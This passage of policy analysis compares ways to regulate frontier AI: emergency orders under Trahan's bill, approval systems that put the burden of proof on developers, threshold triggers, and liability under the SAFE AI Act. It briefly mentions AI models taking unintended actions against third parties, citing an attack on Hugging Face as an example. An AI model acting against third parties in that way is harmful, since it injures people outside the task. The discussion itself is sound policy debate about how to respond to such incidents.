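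Under Trahan's July bill, a company subject to an emergency order could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce had to justify it. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. These protections are sensible when an official can shut down a product overnight. But the Secretary would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the company would hold most of it. An approval system like MONITOR's would instead let the regulator withhold permission until the company had produced enough evidence.

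Putting the burden on developers has drawbacks too. Large companies can afford lawyers and long safety cases more easily than small ones. Westover's objection to outside auditors also applies to regulators, who might approve weak cases under pressure. If they accepted only truly convincing cases, they might approve no models, even safe ones.

A regulator could let a company release models under ordinary rules until a model reached a listed threshold or an incident occurred that the company couldn't explain. The company would then have to justify continuing. The list wouldn't have to be complete, because an unexplained incident would have the same effect as reaching a threshold. In OpenAI's case, the burden of justification would have shifted to the company in June at the latest. The weak point is deciding whether an explanation is good enough, so the regulator would need testers who could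 check it.

Liability does not require a list of dangers. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face would have a claim whether or not anyone had foreseen the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology cautions, in its comments on another proposal, that liability for severe harms is only a principle until someone turns it into a workable standard. The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies far too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because they cannot pay more than they own. A company with $100 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it.
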